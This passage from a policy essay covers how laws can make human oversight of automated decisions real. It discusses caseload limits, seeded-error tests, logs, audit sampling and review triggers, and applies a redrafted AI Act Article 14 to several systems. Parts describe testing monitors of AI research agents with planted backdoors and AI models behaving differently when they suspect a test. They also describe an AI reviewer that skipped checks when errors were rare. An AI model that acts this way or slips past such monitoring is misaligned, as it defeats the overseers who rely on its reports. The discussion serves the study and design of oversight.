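Each of these limits can delay or prevent decisions that people want. A limit on refusals does the least damage, because an organisation short of reviewers can still grant claims. The benefits office would hold only its 4,000 daily refusals for review, but reviewing them at 42 minutes each would still take 400 officers. If the office can afford only 40, nine in ten refusals join a growing backlog, and those claimants cannot appeal because they have no decision to appeal.

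Naito calculates that if the workload rises by 30 per cent a year, doubling a fixed staff postpones overload by only 2.6 years. At that growth rate, an office that starts at full capacity and never hires could review about 7 per cent of incoming cases after ten years. Naito proposes that applicants who make heavy use of reviewers should wait longer instead of paying a fee, so that rich applicants could not buy greater access. In a simulation with assumed figures, the whole scheme delayed overload by a median of three years compared with improving supervision alone, and Naito presents it as a way to gain time.

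Limiting intake is also legally difficult. In 2007 the US patent office adopted a rule that limited each patent application to 25 claims as of right, but withdrew it two years later after a court challenge. A benefits office has even less freedom to turn people away. When demand for an essential service keeps growing, none of these measures is adequate, and the legislature has to pay for more reviewers, accept long waits or allow decisions that nobody reviews.

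Competition from rivals under looser rules is a smaller problem than it first appears. A benefits office has no foreign competitor, and a limit on insurance denials can bind every insurer that sells in the state. Strict rules can also help an industry by making clear what it must build. Huang (2026), in *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard*, reports that US regulators were considering dropping the requirement for steering wheels in driverless vehicles while China was preparing a mandatory safety standard. Suppliers thought the changes could speed up the spread of robotaxis. Cheng (2026), in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, reports that China has since introduced the standard, which takes effect next July.

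The reply fails when the work can move. A trading firm can route its orders through another country, and a company that develops AI agents can test them where no pace limit applies. In war, the enemy may set the pace. A national legislature can still regulate what happens on its own territory, but firms that obey its limit will be at a disadvantage unless countries reach an agreement.

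## Drafting tests, audits and review dates

Limiting a reviewer's workload does not ensure that they notice errors, so a law can also require evidence that review works, both before an organisation starts using a system and while it is in use.

### Ben Green's survey and proposal

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 documents on how people should oversee algorithms in the public sector, including 23 laws or bills. Twenty of the 41 restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does, and 14 stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven require "meaningful" human input, but none defines it precisely.

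Green finds two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests people cannot do what the policies ask of them. Police in London, for example, judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Second, a promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad system and then blame the staff who use it. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

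Green searched recent legislation, academic papers and news stories, so the survey is not exhaustive. Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a specific decision. The evidence therefore counts heavily against having people approve every output, but less against having them supervise a whole system, which Article 14 of the AI Act appears to allow.

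Green proposes that agencies justify a system in writing before they use it. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be banned however accurate the software is. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It could let a trustworthy algorithm make routine decisions mostly by itself, but it could not use an untrustworthy one for decisions that need much discretion. In cases between these, people would decide without the algorithm unless research showed that it improved their decisions.

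If people and software will work together, the agency would test the arrangement first on members of the public and then on practitioners, and plan how to monitor it afterwards. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green's model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology. Oversight would be assumed not to work until the agency proved that it did. None of the policies Green surveyed required such a test before use.

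The proposal puts the burden of proof in the right place, but a test before use shows only how people perform at the workload tested. If officers pass while reviewing ten claims a day and later have to review a thousand, the approval still stands. Laboratory results may also be a poor guide to performance on the job. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks and proxy measures. Green's plan for later monitoring is therefore as important as the first test, and a law would have to specify what that monitoring measures.

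### Checklists, and what an inspector can see

A checklist is the easiest way to check compliance. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give three items that an auditor might derive from Article 14: the overseer has been told about automation bias, the overseer has had adequate training, and the system has a stop button. A benefits office with four officers and 40,000 claims a day could meet all three, even though the officers would have far too many claims to review each one properly.

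The alternative is to observe overseers at work for a set period and record whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. This takes money and expertise, and the results may not apply to another office. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and adding a test if the result is unclear. But the overloaded office would clearly pass the checklist, so a high caseload should lead to a test whatever the checklist shows.

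*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* explains that inspectors prefer to check procedure because they can see whether an office assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person could really overturn a wrong output. The paper cites a trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance, and checking their qualifications would not have revealed this.

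With better paperwork, an inspector would at least know what to test. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) provides a template for recording who monitors which signals and how often. In its example, software scores job applicants from videos. One overseer looks for poor audio or accents that may distort an individual's score, and another tracks how scores shift between groups.

Some inspectors will soon be able to run tests themselves. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act (Council of the European Union, 2026) lets the EU's AI Office enter a company's premises, order access to its AI systems and appoint outside auditors. These powers mainly cover systems built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, or built into very large online platforms. They extend to a deployer only if it is also the provider or part of the provider's group, so a national authority would usually be responsible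 for testing a benefits office's system.

### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, someone mixes known errors into a reviewer's cases and counts how many the reviewer catches. Many countries require this at airports, where software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners learn immediately when they have spotted a test image, and must retrain if their monthly score falls below a set standard.

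A benefits office could run one as follows:

1. An outside tester collects real mistakes from past appeals and audits, and builds files for invented claimants that repeat them.
2. The tester prepares an equal number of similar files that the software has decided correctly.
3. The office's case system slips both kinds into the officers' ordinary queues at random times.
4. The system records what each officer does, stops any letter or payment from going out, and then tells the officer that the file was a test.
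5. The tester calculates the share of errors caught and the share of correct decisions overturned.

Those two shares are *s* and *f* in the earlier formula for when review does more good than harm. If the test included no correct files, an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

A single officer's score is imprecise. An officer who reviews ten claims a day for 220 days sees 2,200 a year, of which 44 contain a seeded error if the rate is one in 50. When an officer's true catch rate is 60 per cent, the measured rate will usually fall between about 45 and 75 per cent. An office with 400 officers gets 17,600 results a year and can measure its overall rate to within one percentage point. The tests would take 4 per cent of the officers' time, including the correct files.

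*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, proposes the same method for companies whose AI agents do research. A tester would plant flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, throughout the agents' work and count how many get past both the monitoring software and the human reviewers. Outsiders have already tested the software at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable published test of the reviewers. They point out that US rules already require clinical laboratories to process test samples alongside those of real patients, with the known results withheld from the laboratory.

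Tests during ordinary work are better evidence than an occasional inspection. GAO's *Airport Passenger Screening* reports that in 2003 the US airport security agency relied mainly on covert tests by its own inspectors, which it regarded as only a "snapshot". The agency planned to start projecting threat images during normal screening.

### How to pass a seeded test without reviewing well

An organisation that designs its own test can seed it with errors that are easy to catch. In the greenhouse gas experiment, people caught 82 per cent of wrong digits but only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the rules. An office with the same catch rates could report 82 per cent by seeding only wrong digits. If its real errors were split evenly between the two kinds, its true rate would be about 57 per cent. The tester should therefore match the seeded errors to those found in appeals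 and audits, though this still leaves out errors that nobody has found.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the test cases. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that projected weapons sometimes look unrealistic because of visual artefacts or implausible scenarios. An invented benefits claimant with no history in other government records would stand out in the same way. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate real detection rates, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

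The number of seeded errors also affects the result. Lijo gave an AI reviewer financial drafts to check and told it truthfully how many contained an error. It checked more as the error rate rose, and at 2 per cent it checked nothing in three cases out of four. A test in which every fifth draft was wrong would have made this reviewer look far more careful than it would be in ordinary use. People are also worse at spotting rare targets. If the office's software is wrong in 0.1 per cent of cases and the tester seeds errors into another 2 per cent, officers see about 21 times as many errors as before. That may keep them alert, which is good for claimants, but the office cannot assume they will stay as alert if the tests stop.

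A test can also miss the cases that get the least attention. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, found in *Meaningful human involvement* that some employers meaningfully reviewed successful job applicants but rubber-stamped the rejection of those whom software had scored poorly. Such an employer would score well on a test that covered only shortlisted applicants. In its audit toolkit, *Human review*, the ICO tells organisations to document their sampling method and give reviewers a manageable caseload, but it lists "mystery shopping" with misleading information only as an option.

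Finally, the results have to reach somebody who can act on them. In its 2016 report *Aviation Security*, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed airports' reporting of their threat-image results from 2009 to 2014. It found that individual airports were not submitting results to the national database as agency policy required. GAO attributed this to incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading, so the airports were not necessarily hiding poor scores. A law could avoid the problem by having the outside tester send results directly to the regulator.

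### What a log can prove

The licensing office in the first section logged 40,000 human approvals a day. Even if that log were tamper-proof, it would not show that any officer could have refused. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, analyses what a record needs to establish a fact of this kind. To establish that a human could have intervened, the record must show that someone had the authority to do so at that moment and enough time left, which a bare list of actions and times does not show.

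Janssen claims only that this information is necessary. A record can contain all of it and still be false or incomplete, and an officer with authority and time may not look at the file. Janssen plans to have three panels of experts answer the same questions from different kinds of record but has not yet reported results, so for now only argument supports the claim.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists signs of real review that a good record could contain. They include the typical review time compared with the time available, whether reviewers wrote down their own judgement before seeing the machine's, and how often they override the machine compared with how often it is wrong. On this account, someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. As with agreement rates under Article 22, that inference is unfair to an individual when errors are rare. If one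 decision in a thousand is wrong, an officer who reviews 1,000 claims has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no errors.

The record should also show how cases reached the reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on the reviewers' competence. If software sends officers only the claims it rates as low-confidence, a log of excellent reviews provides no evidence about its mistakes on claims it rates as high-confidence.

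Logs are much better evidence that a file was not reviewed than that it was. If a log shows that an officer approved a 20-page file two and a half seconds after opening it, the officer did not read it, and no seeded test is needed. A law should therefore require offices to record when files are opened and let regulators search those records. It should use seeded tests for reviewers who spend enough time to have read the file.

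### What a random sample can prove

Seeded tests measure reviewers' performance. To estimate how many wrong decisions the office issues, an auditor can thoroughly examine a random sample of finished cases.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random cases contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who wants 95 per cent confidence looks for the error rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5 per cent chance:

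(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This formula gives the earlier figure of about 3,000 error-free cases needed to show an error rate below 0.1 per cent. The total number of decisions hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample. The same 3,000 cases are enough whether an office makes a million decisions or a hundred million, so auditors can still check the overall error rate when there are too many decisions to review one by one.

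But an error rate of 0.1 per cent still means 1,000 wrong decisions in a million. The limit rises if the auditor finds errors in the sample:

| Errors found in 3,000 cases | True error rate is below (95% confidence) | Wrong decisions that rate allows in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 1,600 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 2,600 |
| 10 | 0.57% | 5,700 |

At 42 minutes each, 3,000 cases take one officer 300 working days. Showing that fewer than ten decisions in a million are wrong would take 300,000 cases with no wrong decisions, or 30,000 working days.

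These figures assume that auditors recognise every error. If they catch only 60 per cent, 3,000 apparently clean cases put the upper limit on the error rate at 0.17 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Testing auditors on cases with planted errors would measure the share they catch.

An office could also cheat by drawing repeated samples until one contained no errors. With a true error rate of 0.1 per cent, each sample of 3,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of containing no errors, so an office that drew 14 samples would have slightly better than even odds of getting at least one without errors to show the regulator. The regulator should therefore choose the cases itself, or fix the sampling method in advance and require the office to report every result.

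Small groups, such as the claimants with foreign birth certificates, need separate samples. To show an error rate below 1 per cent in that group, the auditor would need around 300 cases from it, all without an error. Twenty such groups would need around 6,000 cases, and someone would first have to work out which groups to test.

Even a well-drawn audit sample of 3,000 people out of a million leaves the cases of the other 99.7 per cent unexamined. A legislature can learn from the sample that an office makes few mistakes, but the audit does not give a hearing to the people who suffer them. Those people need review on request, whatever the audit finds.

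### Review dates and triggers

Test results go out of date as a system grows. Legislators usually deal with change by setting a date for reviewing the law. The AI Act's evaluation clause, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 112* page, requires the Commission to review the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year. The Commission must also report on matters including the supervision system by 2 August 2028 and on the whole Act by 2 August 2029, then repeat both reports every four years. The clause highlights authorities' resources, fines and technical standards. It does not mention reviewers' caseloads or how many errors they catch, though the general report could cover both.

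The 2026 amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amendment postponed the high-risk duties but did not change these review dates. The 2028 report is now due eight months after the duties start for listed uses such as credit and hiring, and on the same day they start for regulated products. Older systems intended for public authorities do not have to comply until August 2030. Both first reports are due before then, and the next general report is not due until 2033.

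If the number of decisions doubles every year, it grows sixteenfold between two reports four years apart. Even a yearly review, such as the one NSPM-11 orders for US weapons policy, can be too slow. Claude led under 1 per cent of Anthropic's research and development in February and 26 per cent in August, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

A trigger requires a new test when something measurable changes, such as the number of decisions per reviewer, the system's pace or the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch. Pistillo and colleagues suggest tracking the time from an agent's action to the repair of any harm. If an incident produced 5,000 alerts and staff could examine only 50 a week, the backlog would take almost two years to clear. The delay would start growing at once, which a government could treat as a warning.

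A new software version should also be a trigger, even if its accuracy hardly changes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 29.6 per cent of its work and the other needed 39.2 per cent.

Triggers based on small samples produce false alarms. Suppose reviewers must catch 60 per cent of seeded errors and on average catch 65 per cent. With 100 seeded errors a month, chance would put their score below 60 per cent about one month in eight. With 1,000, this would almost never happen. The law also has to measure growth from the last test the organisation passed. If it compared each month with the month before, an office whose caseload grew by 10 per cent a month could triple it in a year without reaching a 20 per cent threshold.

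Fixed review dates are still useful because they apply even if nobody measures anything, and no organisation can avoid them by staying just below a threshold. They also prompt legislators to ask whether the system should exist at all, which a fall in the catch rate does not. A good law would have both fixed dates and triggers. The EU has an early opportunity to add triggers, since the Commission must publish a template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. The Commission could use the template to request caseloads and catch rates without any change to Article 14, although providers would need those figures from their customers.

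### A redraft, tried on three systems

A duty like Article 14 could combine these tests and triggers with the capacity and pace limits from the previous section:

> (1) Before using a system for a listed purpose, a deployer must test its own staff at the planned workload and show that they catch the share of seeded errors set by the regulator and that their corrections do more good than harm. (2) A person must examine every decision contested by someone it affects. The regulator must set a minimum time for each examination and a maximum backlog, and the system must pause when the backlog exceeds that maximum. (3) An independent tester must seed errors into the reviewers' work every month and check a random sample of finished decisions every quarter, with separate samples for refusals and for groups at particular risk. (4) If staff cannot respond before harm becomes permanent, clause (1) does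 not apply. Instead, the system must delay the action or stay within automatic limits that a named person has set and tested. (5) The deployer must repeat its tests if the software changes, if the catch rate falls below the required share, or if the number of decisions per reviewer or the system's pace has doubled since the deployer last passed. Until it passes again, the deployer must return to the workload at which it last passed. (6) The regulator's figures expire after three years unless it renews them on new evidence.

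The benefits office refuses 4,000 claimants a day. If one in 20 contests the decision, officers must examine 208 cases a day, including the test files. At 42 minutes each, that takes 21 officers. The independent tester needs about five more people to check 3,000 finished cases a quarter. The office has only four officers now, but a total of 26 people is realistic, unlike the earlier figure of 4,000. If the caseload doubled without new staff, the office would have to repeat its tests.

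Many claimants would still lose money they are entitled to. If 2 per cent of refusals are wrong, the software wrongly refuses 80 people a day. Even if half of them contest the decision and officers correct 60 per cent of those cases, 56 people a day go without a remedy while the office complies with every paragraph of the draft. The quarterly sample would show roughly how many such cases there are, but the draft sets no maximum, because a country must decide politically how many wrongful refusals to accept. The sample would also miss the faulty birth certificate rule unless somebody had already listed the claimants it affects as a group at risk.

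A fleet of agents at an AI company would probably not satisfy the draft's first paragraph. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people examine about 50 of them. If those 50 were picked at random, a flagged error would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. Software picks the more worrying transcripts, which improves the chance, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher for people to catch even a quarter of the errors. To comply, the company would have to hire far more reviewers, run fewer agents or persuade the legislature to count the monitoring software as a reviewer. The last option would abandon the idea that a person oversees each serious case, though under the draft the company would at least have to ask for it openly.

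The fifth paragraph is also hard to apply to agents, because nobody has settled what counts as one decision. A company could combine 20 commands into one and report fewer decisions. The regulator could instead count events that outsiders can also observe, such as payments, messages sent and changes to live systems. Seeded errors also have limits when testing oversight of agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all the ways a flexible agent might fail, so a tester can seed only the kinds of failure that somebody has imagined. The tester must also remove every planted flaw that gets through. If people and software caught 99 per cent of 1,000 planted flaws, the tester would still have to remove ten from working code.

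The missile defence system on the earlier ship falls under the fourth paragraph, because its operator cannot abort a mistaken shot in time. Delaying every shot could let a missile sink the ship, so the navy would have to rely on automatic limits, such as a ban on firing into corridors that friendly aircraft use. The ban protects aircraft in the corridor but lets through a missile that takes the same route, and neither a downed aircraft nor a missile strike can be undone.

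Most of the other paragraphs also fail. Nobody aboard a wrongly targeted aircraft can contest the decision. The navy cannot cut the crew's workload to the level at which they last passed, because the enemy decides how many missiles to fire. Real engagements are also too rare to sample. Thirty engagements without a mistake would show only that the error rate is below about 10 per cent, and 3,000 error-free simulations would prove little if the enemy did something the simulation left out. The navy's lawyers can still require human judgement before the system is active, when a commander has hours to decide whether to switch it on, where it may fire and when it must switch off.
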